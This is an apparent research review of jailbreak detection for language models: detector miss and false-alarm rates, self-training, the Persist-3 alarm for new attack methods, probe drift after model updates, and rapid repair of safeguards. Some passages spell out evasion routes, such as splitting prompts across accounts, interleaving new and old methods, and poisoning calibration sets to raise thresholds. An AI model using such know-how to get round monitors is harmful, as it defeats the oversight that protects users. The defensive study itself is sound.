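| Method | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Continuous Detector, retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
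| Active Monitoring, jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer | 4.1% | not reported |
| Active Monitoring, all jailbreak attempts | 18.5% | not reported |

Active Monitoring has no retrained version because it has no training step, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. Its high miss rate for all attempts is mostly by design, since its first step discards attempts that got no harmful answer. Some of its false alarms came from users who asked for something harmful and got it without a jailbreak. Others came from sensitive words, as when the system flagged a request for a short summary of research on how the media inform parents about child abuse.

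Active Monitoring did better than the Continuous Detector on attacks that were new to both. The researchers generated these jailbreaks automatically with two programs, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, Active Monitoring caught 51 percent of those from AutoDAN and 79 percent of those from GCG, while the Continuous Detector caught 10 and 14 percent. Active Monitoring's misses came mainly from its second step, because the language model had trouble finding where the attack ended and the request began when part of the prompt was gibberish.

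It also caught about three-quarters of the ordinary jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer and escaped the Continuous Detector. That figure is rough because the Continuous Detector missed only about eight of the 3,900 jailbreaks at a 1 percent false positive rate.

### One million conversations

Error rates this low can still leave human reviewers with mostly false alarms, because harmless conversations far outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of which contain a jailbreak, and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a false negative rate of 0.3 percent. On average, the detector catches nearly all 100 jailbreaks but also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

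In general, if a share *b* of conversations contain jailbreaks, the share of alarms that are real is

*b*(1 − FNR) / [*b*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*)FPR],

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. When *b* is very small, the false positive rate largely decides the result. Moving the threshold from a 0.1 percent to a 1 percent false positive rate would add about 9,000 false alarms and, by the study's figures, catch a tenth of a jailbreak more.

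If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, 1,100 alarms take about 92 hours. A service with a million conversations a day would need a dozen full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of users who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers who find ten false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly. An alarm that is wrong this often can justify a closer look at a conversation, but it hardly justifies banning an account automatically.

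A second automatic check could shorten the queue. If Active Monitoring tested only the 1,100 flagged conversations, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms and between 81 and 96 of the jailbreaks. Roughly nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. Assuming unrelated errors is optimistic, because a plainly harmful request with no jailbreak in it could trigger a false alarm in both systems. Piet and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which Active Monitoring checks everything the first detector did not flag. That halved the misses to 0.1 percent and raised the false positive rate from 1 to 1.1 percent. In the million conversations, this means 1,000 extra false alarms for a tenth of an extra jailbreak, which is not worthwhile unless some of the attacks are new.

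The figure of 100 jailbreaks is only an illustration. The researchers found 54 in their WildChat sample, or about one prompt in 365, and at that rate nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be real. But WildChat's conversations came from an open service without filtering, and people may have used many of the jailbreaks for nothing worse than crude jokes. An operator that cares only about attempts to get help with weapons or serious cyberattacks should expect a much lower rate.

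The false positive rate can also turn out higher than planned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity. They set the thresholds so that 5 percent of a tidy collection of written instructions would raise an alarm, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector's false positive rate rose to between 12 and 27 percent, depending on the model. In the million-conversation example, five times the planned rate would mean 5,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 51 would be real.

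Setting the threshold on real traffic fixed much of this problem, but at a false positive rate of about 1 percent, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak. These detectors were trained mostly on plain harmful requests, whereas the Continuous Detector was trained on jailbreaks very similar to those in its test, so their results are not directly comparable. But 41.6 percent may be closer to what an operator should expect from a detector trained on few examples of the attacks it faces.

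### When a detector learns its own mistakes

The base rate matters for self-training as well as for human review. About one prompt in six in JailbreaksOverTime is a jailbreak. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, it adds about 20 wrong jailbreak labels to the training data and nearly 3,900 correct ones. In the million conversations, the same error rates give 1,000 wrong jailbreak labels and 100 correct ones, so 91 percent of the "jailbreaks" used to retrain the detector would be harmless.

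Self-training has already failed in malware detection. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) describe DroidEvolver, a self-trained detector for Android phones. Its performance collapsed once other researchers corrected flaws in the original tests, including an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps. The detector had been confirming its own errors, a failure known as self-poisoning. An improved version also declined quickly when it learned only from its own labels. Piet and colleagues saw no self-poisoning, but they kept the ratio at about one in six, so their result doesn't show that a live service could safely retrain without human labels.

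New techniques cause the opposite error. The Continuous Detector missed about 90 percent of the harmful AutoDAN prompts. If these prompts had appeared in its weekly traffic, it would have labelled most of them harmless and then trained on those labels, which could have made it even less likely to catch later AutoDAN prompts.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error in a detector sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of the researchers work. The March 2026 version caught only 43 percent of requests for help with gambling, a category it had not learned to block. It also flagged two-thirds of harmless role-play prompts. Self-training would have reinforced both errors. Sangfor instead has analysts confirm each new threat, which takes them about two hours, before its largely automated system retrains the detector. The researchers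 keep this human check partly because it makes it harder for an attacker to poison the training data.

JailbreaksOverTime doesn't cover deliberate poisoning, because it assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. On a public service, an attacker could open many accounts and send prompts that shift slightly each week from ordinary fiction towards a jailbreak. If the detector labelled the early prompts harmless, it would learn to accept the later ones.

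It would be safer to combine the study's two methods by having Active Monitoring find candidates and people confirm them before they enter the training data, much as Piet and colleagues suggest. Human labels for even a small random sample of the traffic the detector passed would also give the operator some warning that self-training was going wrong. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a statistical alarm for the same purpose that goes off when the mix of incoming attacks changes. All of this requires the provider to keep prompts, which some business customers don't allow.

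### Attacks that look different

JailbreaksOverTime may also be easier than live traffic because nearly all its jailbreaks come from two collections and all its harmless prompts from a third, so a detector could score well partly by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found this problem in similar tests. He trained detectors on 18 collections of prompts and measured how often they scored a malicious prompt higher than a harmless one. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training data, as is usual, one detector did this 99.6 percent of the time. When he tested it on a collection left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2 percent, and detectors built on other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points. Piet and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so nobody knows how much accuracy their detector would lose in one.

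Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, instead sorted jailbreaks by strategy, trained a detector on all types except one, and tested it on the missing type. Their best detector missed 1.7 percent of jailbreaks when it had trained on every type. When tested on a type left out of training, it missed none for two types, 4 percent for two others, and 8 percent for "ethical appeals", which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. The researchers attribute the 8 percent to how little ethical appeals resemble the other strategies. The two types with no misses were closely similar to a type in the training data.

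These miss rates are much lower than the Continuous Detector's 86 to 90 percent on the machine-generated attacks, probably in part because a held-out type of human-written jailbreak often shares vocabulary with the other types, such as references to OpenAI or to the model's guidelines. GCG, by contrast, adds strings that no person would write. The test was also easier than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues had labelled only a small share of the jailbreaks by hand and used classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80 percent to sort the rest, so some examples of the held-out type probably remained in the training data. They also give no false positive rate for the held-out types, so the 8 percent miss rate might be higher at a threshold with few enough false positives for practical use. Most of their jailbreaks also came from the same public collection whose labels Piet and colleagues had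 found unreliable.

Both studies depend on jailbreaks that people chose to share, and techniques that criminals keep to themselves may not resemble anything on JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their main data because they were rarer and costly, and required expertise. That assumption was reasonable for 2023, but UK AISI's automated method of February 2026 makes it weaker now.

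Narrow jailbreaks are a particular problem for Active Monitoring. Only one of its ten test requests concerns hacking, so a jailbreak that worked only on cyber requests, as UK AISI's jailbreak for Fable 5 may have, would produce one type of harm, well short of the required five. An operator could replace the list with ten cyber requests, but then the count of harm types would no longer show whether the model had answered the new request or repeated its answer to the old one. The operator would need a judge that compares each answer with its request.

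As Piet and colleagues built them, both methods examine a single prompt, so they miss attacks spread over many messages. Journalists pressed Claude Opus 4.6 over a long conversation until it planned an election influence campaign, and there may have been no single message from which Active Monitoring could have extracted a template. Sangfor's system has the same limit. Its customers' traffic is overwhelmingly single exchanges, and Ming and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

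## A statistical alarm for attack methods not seen before

A detector that classifies prompts one at a time can catch a jailbreak without indicating that the technique is new. Evaluators need to know when a technique is new, because it can make earlier test results out of date.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, by Xunlei Qian and colleagues at Michigan State University, describes Persist-3, an alarm for attack methods not seen before. Given a series of attack prompts, it tests whether any single known method could plausibly have produced the most recent ones. In the paper, a "source" is an attack method used on a particular model.

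### Reading a prompt inside the model

Persist-3 uses the model's internal representation of a prompt rather than its wording. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers to the next. Prompts with very different wording can produce similar numbers if the model processes them similarly. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so a detector that uses them needs little extra computation. But only whoever runs the model can record them, so an agency that buys access to a commercial model can't normally build such a detector itself.

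*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) gives some evidence that a model's internal activity can help identify jailbreaks. A simple classifier could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts in all eight openly available models tested, often from the early layers. The researchers then took a version of Llama 3.1 without its safety training and made it skip the layers whose activity most resembled a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. However, the jailbreaks were mostly role-play and similar instructions, and those used for training and testing trace back to the same public collection. None were machine-optimised attacks, so the result provides little evidence about new methods.

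Other detectors compare a new prompt with stored examples. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes one such detector, MTK. At each layer, MTK ranks a bank of harmless and malicious reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt, on the theory that harmless prompts cluster while jailbreaks drift away from them. MTK still judges each prompt separately. Persist-3 also measures distances but adds up evidence from several prompts.

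### From one prompt to a p-value

The operator starts with a set of prompts from each known source and holds some of them back for calibration. Persist-3 compresses the representation of each prompt to at most 32 numbers, keeping the directions in which the known attacks vary most. For a new prompt *x*, it then calculates a squared distance from each known source *k*:

*S*ₖ(*x*) = (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*ₖ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)

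*z* is the compressed representation of the new prompt, and *μ*ₖ is the average for source *k*. *Σ*ₖ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the source's prompts vary in each direction and which variations occur together. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so the multiplication works. If each prompt were represented by one number instead of 32, the formula would reduce to ((*z* − *μ*)/*σ*)², the squared number of standard deviations between the prompt and the average.

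A distance of 40 might be ordinary for one source and extreme for another. Persist-3 therefore converts each distance into a conformal p-value, which ranks the new prompt among the calibration prompts:

*p*ₖ(*x*) = (1 + *m*) / (*n*ₖ + 1)

*n*ₖ is the number of calibration prompts from source *k*, and *m* is how many of them lie at least as far from the source's average as the new prompt does. Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts. If 49 of them are at least as far away, the p-value is 0.5 and the new prompt looks typical of the source. If none are, the p-value is 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 prompts.

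When a prompt comes from source *k*, it is equally likely to land at any position in this ranking, so its p-value will be 0.05 or lower at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any distribution of distances, as long as the new prompt and the calibration prompts are sampled from the source in the same way.

### From p-values to an alarm

One prompt in twenty from a known source will have a p-value of 0.05 or lower by chance, so a single low value proves little. Persist-3 takes the negative natural logarithm of each p-value and averages it over the last ten prompts:

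*C*ₖ(*t*) = −(1/10) × [ln *p*ₖ(*x*ₜ) + ln *p*ₖ(*x*ₜ₋₁) + … + ln *p*ₖ(*x*ₜ₋₉)]

The letter *t* numbers the prompts in order of arrival. *C*ₖ(*t*) measures the evidence against source *k*, and the logarithm gives low p-values much more weight than high ones. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0.7 to the average, 0.05 contributes 3.0, and 0.01 contributes 4.6. If the prompts come from source *k*, their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *C*ₖ(*t*) stays near 1.

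Persist-3 then takes the smallest of these averages across all known sources:

*C*(*t*) = minₖ *C*ₖ(*t*)

The alarm goes off when *C*(*t*) reaches a threshold *τ* for three prompts in a row. The researchers used only known sources to set *τ*, choosing the lowest value that kept false alarms within fixed limits. The resulting *τ* was 2.386 for short streams of prompts and 2.556 for long ones.

Suppose an operator knows two sources, A (role-play templates) and B (machine-generated strings), and has 99 calibration prompts for each. Suppose also that the sources differ so much that every prompt from one gets the lowest possible p-value, 0.01, when tested against the other.

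| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Smaller value | Reaches 2.386? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | No |
| All from B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| All from a new method, with p-values of 0.05 against A and 0.01 against B | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 | Yes |

When all ten prompts come from A, the evidence against B is very strong. Many standard ways of combining statistical tests reject the overall hypothesis as soon as one part fails, so they would raise an alarm here even though the attacker is using a familiar method. Taking the minimum avoids this, because the smallest average exceeds the threshold only if every known source fits badly.

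Requiring three crossings in a row screens out brief chance crossings, which lets the operator use a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms. In a test on short streams, Persist-3 detected 46.7 percent of new sources, compared with 20.7 percent for an alarm that needed only one crossing. Its average delay was only slightly longer, at 8.9 prompts instead of 7.8. Requiring four crossings raised detection to 52.1 percent, but the researchers had already chosen three and kept it.

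### How many new methods Persist-3 detects

The main test used eleven attack methods on four open models. In each of 330 runs, Qian and colleagues withheld one method and treated the others as known. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched from a known method to the withheld one after the first 500. Persist-3 raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8 percent of these streams. It raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method.

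A rival detector, SR-DKW, found the new method in 64.8 percent of streams, also without a false alarm in those 1,835. It keeps a running total over the whole stream:

*R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁) × [1 + *λ*(1 − 2*p*ₜ)]

*p*ₜ is the largest p-value that the latest prompt has against any known source, corrected slightly upward because the calibration sets are limited. *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each prompt affects SR-DKW's total. Weak evidence that would never set off Persist-3 can build up in this total. A corrected p-value of 0.3 on every prompt gives an average of 1.2 in Persist-3, far below the threshold. With *λ* = 1, the same value multiplies SR-DKW's total by 1.4 each time, and the total passes the threshold used in the test within ten prompts.

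Persist-3 has a lower detection rate than SR-DKW, but its decision depends only on the last twelve prompts (three overlapping windows of ten), whereas SR-DKW's total can keep growing by chance. In a follow-up test with the same thresholds and longer streams, SR-DKW had raised a false alarm in 14.8 percent of streams by 1,000 prompts from one known source, compared with 1.0 percent for Persist-3. SR-DKW did well in the main test partly because the researchers had chosen its threshold on streams of the same length. A live service's stream has no fixed length, so the operator would have to reset the total from time to time. If that is practical, SR-DKW's extra detections probably justify the resets.

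Both detectors have difficulty with new methods that resemble old ones. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between Persist-3's detection rate and the withheld method's separation from its nearest known source was 0.98. The paper also proves a lower limit on the chance of detection, which approaches certainty as the window grows:

1 − 3 Σₖ exp(−2*W*Δₖ² / *b*ₖ²)

*W* is the window length, Δₖ is the amount by which the average evidence against source *k* exceeds the threshold, and *b*ₖ = ln(*n*ₖ + 1) is the most that one prompt can contribute. With a window of ten prompts, the formula often guarantees nothing. For example, if there are seven known sources with 99 calibration prompts each, and a new method's evidence averages 3.0 against all of them, the lower bound on the detection probability is below zero. Guaranteeing 95 percent detection would take a window of about 170 prompts.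 Actual detection can be much better than this worst-case bound, but the support for Persist-3 comes from its test results, not the theorem.

### Adding the alarm to an existing filter

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2, an old model, to see what the alarms would add to two existing filters, MTK and a classifier called Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, every later prompt in the stream goes to stricter review, and the replay assumes that this review stops every harmful answer. The table gives the share of originally successful attacks that each combination stopped.

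| Filter | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

These gains of 7 to 10 percentage points are less impressive than they look because, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, sending more prompts to review can never reduce the number of attacks stopped. A fairer test is whether reviewing the prompts flagged by the alarms stops more attacks than reviewing the same number of prompts chosen at random.

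Persist-3 and SR-DKW probably did no better than a random choice from the prompts that MTK or Prompt Guard 2 let through. MTK missed 1,047 of the successful attacks in the replay. If it flagged the same share of prompts in these streams as in streams of known methods, it let through about 11,000 of the 29,200 prompts. A random choice from these would have included about 9.5 successful attacks per 100 prompts, while Persist-3 found 7.3 and SR-DKW found 7.7. For Prompt Guard 2, the same estimate for a random choice is 6.1 per 100, compared with 5.3 for Persist-3 and 5.8 for SR-DKW.

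An alarm for unfamiliar attack methods won't necessarily be good at finding successful ones, since a new method can easily fail. Its main benefit would be to warn the people who maintain the safeguards early, but the replay didn't measure that benefit.

### Traffic that breaks the assumptions

The test streams contained only attack prompts. On a real service, another detector would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, and it would let some harmless prompts through. A request for a cake recipe resembles no known attack, so its p-values would probably be low against every source, and a run of such requests could set off the alarm. If only one flagged conversation in eleven is a real jailbreak, as in the earlier example of a million conversations, most of the stream would be harmless prompts. An attack that the first detector missed would never reach Persist-3, and that detector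 is most likely to miss new methods.

The operator could add ordinary prompts as another known source. But Persist-3 requires a single source to explain the whole window, so a mixture of ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks could still cause an alarm.

The method also assumes that prompts from one source are independent. If they are, the chance that ten prompts from a known source average 2.386 or more is about 1 in 2,100. But attackers often resend a prompt with small changes. Ten near-copies have nearly the same p-value, so their average reaches 2.386 whenever that p-value is below 0.092, which happens about 1 time in 11. Someone who keeps adjusting one unusual version of an old jailbreak could easily trigger an alarm meant for new jailbreaks.

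Switching between known methods can also cause false alarms. In the example with sources A and B, suppose an attacker moves from A to B. When the window holds six prompts from A and four from B, the evidence against A averages (6 × 1 + 4 × 4.6)/10, or 2.44. The evidence against B is higher, so the smaller value is 2.44, which is above the threshold. The smaller value is still above the threshold with five prompts from each source, and with four from A and six from B. After these three crossings in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm, although every prompt came from a known method.

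In the researchers' short streams, 507 of 10,640 switches between known methods led to an alarm, always within eleven prompts. This is tolerable if attackers switch rarely. But 61 percent of the streams that switched methods every five prompts set off an alarm.

An operator therefore has to decide whose prompts to put in one stream. Combining all customers' prompts would constantly mix several known methods and cause many false alarms. A separate stream for each account avoids this, but an attacker can evade the alarm, which requires three crossings, by sending only two prompts from each account.

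Attackers can also hide a new method among old ones. When the researchers alternated three prompts from a new method with three from a known one, Persist-3 raised an alarm during only 8 percent of the new segments, compared with 45 percent when each segment had twelve prompts. It still raised at least one such alarm in 61 percent of whole streams. An attacker who knew the rule could probably avoid alarms more often, and neither the theory nor the tests cover that case.

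### A good average score can hide a useless threshold

Persist-3's 45.8 percent is an average over eleven methods, some of which it detects much more often than others. Averages can be even more misleading for detectors that judge single prompts. Researchers often rate these detectors by the measure Fomin used, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores an attack higher than a harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

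AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. That choice sets the operating point, which is the false positive rate together with the share of attacks caught. Suppose a detector gives every attack of a certain type the same score, and 60 out of 1,000 harmless prompts score higher. Its AUROC on those attacks is high, at 0.94. But if the operator can accept false alarms on at most 5 percent of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be above the attacks' score, and the detector catches none of them. If the operator can accept 7 percent, the threshold can be low enough to catch them all.

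Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this when they tested MTK on Llama-2. For one attack that adds a machine-made ending to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught none of these attacks. It caught 11.4 percent of them at a rate of 5.4 percent and all of them at 7.6 percent. On a service with a million conversations, moving from 5.4 to 7.6 percent would raise the number of false alarms from about 54,000 to 76,000, and few operators could review even the smaller number.

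In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model that the researchers tested, the detector caught less than a fifth of at least one attack family at the 5 percent setting, even though its AUROC for that family was 0.85 or more. An assessor who sees only a high AUROC should ask what share of each attack family the detector catches at the false positive rate the service will use.

An obvious response to a new jailbreak is to add examples of it to the detector's reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with ones in the style of the attack it kept missing. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2 percent to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. An operator might accept that trade, but on Mistral, detection of the other families fell from 47.2 to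 9.5 percent, and detection of the targeted attack fell as well. Anyone who updates a detector this way needs to retest it on the old attacks as well as the new one.

Measuring only the part of the curve with low false positive rates improves on AUROC. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for false positive rates up to 10 percent. The researchers, from the AI company Reflection AI, built a probe for their own model, using the same general kind of probe as Anthropic's final filter design. On a set of isolated cyber requests, the probe had the highest estimated AUROC, 0.962, but three language models used as classifiers scored higher on the restricted measure.

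The ranking was different on long tasks in which a model uses tools. There, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, one of those three language models, caught 72.7 percent. For this comparison, the researchers set both to flag at most 5 percent of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions, whereas Tehabsim and colleagues saw the flag rate rise on real users' prompts.

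Google DeepMind uses two thresholds to reduce this trade-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model to check. In tests, the language model checked about 8 percent of prompts, and the combined system made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error margins were wide. The company has put probes based on this work into Gemini. The researchers caution that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

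### When the model changes and the threshold does not

A detector that reads internal activity depends on one version of a model, and developers replace their models often. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when the operator keeps the old detector and threshold after an update. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then changed the model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

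An increase in false alarms like that is hard to overlook because users complain. A fall is more dangerous because an operator might welcome it, which makes a loss of detection easier to miss. When the researchers replaced one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model with the next, the probe flagged about a twentieth as many harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also dropped, from 73.8 to 36.5 percent.

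AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, which gave almost no warning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) proposes AUROC-based criteria for deciding when a probe has become outdated. By those criteria, none of the 18 probes was outdated.

Most of the large shifts occurred when a version trained to follow instructions replaced a raw model, a bigger change than most operators make to a live service. The false positive rate doubled or halved in only two of the eight comparisons that started from an instruction-trained model. But an operator can't tell in advance which updates will be harmless.

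The usual remedy takes little work. The operator stores a set of harmless prompts, scores them again with the new model, and picks a new threshold that flags 1 percent of them. Shire and Kim found that this returned the false positive rate to its target in the nine comparisons in their first group. But it also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. If there are 1,000 of them, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who can add ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set can raise the threshold to about the level of those prompts' scores. After such an attack, the probe caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts.

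A check on harmless prompts alone would not expose the damage, so the operator also needs a private set of known harmful prompts to run after each update. Shire and Kim tried such a set against a different kind of sabotage, in which the attacker tampers with the model update itself to hide one category of harm. The harmful prompts exposed every successful attack that both the AUROC criteria and a check on harmless prompts had missed.

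## Repairing a safeguard and testing it again

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can quickly block the exact prompt, but attackers can get around the block by changing a few words. A lasting repair has to cover unseen versions of the attack and leave harmless requests alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Kuszmar's experience with jailbreaks marked "resolved" suggests that companies should also check that the fix still works after every update.

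### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, first set out a general method for such repairs. They doubted that anyone could soon build a filter that resists every attack, so they measured how well a developer could repair one after seeing a few examples. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. The developer finds at least one successful example of the attack.
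2. A language model summarises the trick and writes about 1,000 imitations, spread across different harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the input classifier on these imitations, the original example and a collection of harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the threshold so that the classifier blocks about as many harmless prompts as before.

The imitations matter because a classifier trained on one example may learn the example's subject instead of its technique. Later attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time when the researchers only repeated the example in the training data, and about 1.3 percent of the time when they used the full set of imitations.

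The test used six attack strategies and three models that are now old, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, the researchers prepared an altered version that the classifier never saw in training. For example, one strategy was to write harmful requests in simple ciphers, and its altered version used Morse code.

Retraining after one example of each strategy cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6 percent for the original strategies and by 93.6 percent for the altered versions. If 500 of every 1,000 attacks of each kind had succeeded before the repair, about 2 of the originals and 32 of the altered ones would succeed afterwards. Text-matching rules, which a language model wrote and refined, also cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold but did much worse on the altered versions.

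The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than the original. The comparison may favor the retrained classifier, because the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, which the original had probably never seen. The researchers also used a version of WildChat without inappropriate content, so the test probably included few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a novelist's question about poisons.

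Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happens, which earlier sections showed is difficult. They acknowledge that repair comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Repair works better when misuse takes many exchanges, or when attackers try a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous.

### What later studies add

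Other researchers have confirmed that a classifier can learn a new attack quickly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed that Meta's Llama Guard, without repair, caught 72 percent of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12 percent of prompts that hid the same requests in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. The researchers then built a small classifier that retrains itself when a prompt looks unusual. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates, although one attack took 38.

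Fast learning doesn't help if nothing triggers it. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on threats from Sangfor's customer traffic, two new kinds of misinformation never triggered any learning, because the prompts were in ordinary language and didn't look unusual.

Sangfor's own system provides the best evidence that this kind of repair works outside a laboratory. Between April and June 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the imitations are weak. A repair took 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needed an extra stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times include the two hours analysts spend confirming a threat, but not the time before anyone notices it or the final review before release.

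Sangfor's results also show that a repair may do little against the next attack. Ming and colleagues rate each version by its F1 score, which is close to 100 only if the classifier catches nearly all harmful prompts and nearly all its flags are correct. On an attack that disguises requests as mathematics, the original classifier scored 58. It scored 69 after five repairs for other threats, and 97 after a repair for this one. The extra training in the fifth repair raised the classifier's score on every threat it had already learned, but lowered its score on the mathematical attack from 73 to 69.

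Attackers who adapt to a defence are even harder to stop. In tests described in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two automated attacks that revise their prompts after each failure got past Llama Guard 3 and a second filter. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which such attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against twelve published defences. Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance, and nobody in their test tried to beat the repaired classifier, so the 93.6 percent reduction probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker.

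### A platform modelled on malware defence

Antivirus companies have long assumed that some attacks will get through, and they compete on how quickly they respond. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Cisco that applies this approach to language models.

Every night, a program collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It ranks each possible threat for human analysts with a score from 0 to 5:

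*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the models it affects, *S* is the credibility of the source, and *E* is the ease of carrying out the attack and building a defence. If *T*, *M* and *E* are all 4, a report from a highly trusted source (*S* = 5) scores 4.3, while the same report from a source with little credibility (*S* = 1) scores 3.0. Research preprints get low credibility scores, so a serious attack that first appears in one may have to wait.

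Analysts can respond to a new jailbreak immediately by writing a signature, a rule that blocks prompts containing a particular pattern of text. As a slower response, they can add the technique to a program that generates attack prompts for retraining the main detectors. Peng and colleagues' results support using both, since their text-matching rules worked well on known attacks but poorly on altered ones.

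One database holds all the data, which consists of customers' prompts where contracts allow, public collections, and the results from current and upcoming detectors. People and language models label the prompts. The labels on harmless prompts have to be extremely accurate, because if an operator wants a false positive rate of 0.1 percent but 1 percent of those labels are wrong, most apparent false positives could be labelling errors.

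When Cisco updates a detector, it always installs the new version beside the old one, which it leaves unchanged. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it classifies traffic but doesn't block anything. Staff compare the two versions' results, then move customers across gradually and can switch them back if something goes wrong. This caution comes from experience with ordinary security software, where faulty updates have blocked harmless files and disrupted customers' systems.

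Swanda and colleagues say that use by companies has validated the platform, but they give no measured response times, catch rates or false positive rates. Their paper is good evidence that such a system can be practical to run, but weak evidence that it stops attacks. Its only indication of speed is that releasing a new detector takes several days to weeks. This is compatible with Sangfor's 16 hours, since training a classifier can be much faster than checking that it is safe to release. An assessor should ask a vendor how long it takes to protect every customer after an attack is first seen.

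Some repairs are much faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, combined two software flaws with hostile instructions to the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But programmers can usually trace a software flaw to specific code and correct it there, whereas a jailbreak often exploits something the model learned in training.

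### The same attacks on three Claude models

A new version of a model can be easier to jailbreak than the old one. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to cyberattacks and child exploitation. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of attack:

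- In tree search, an attacker model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones.
- In iterative refinement, it keeps rewriting one prompt in response to refusals.
- In persuasion, it reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback.
- Fixed disguises put the request into a code or a standard template.

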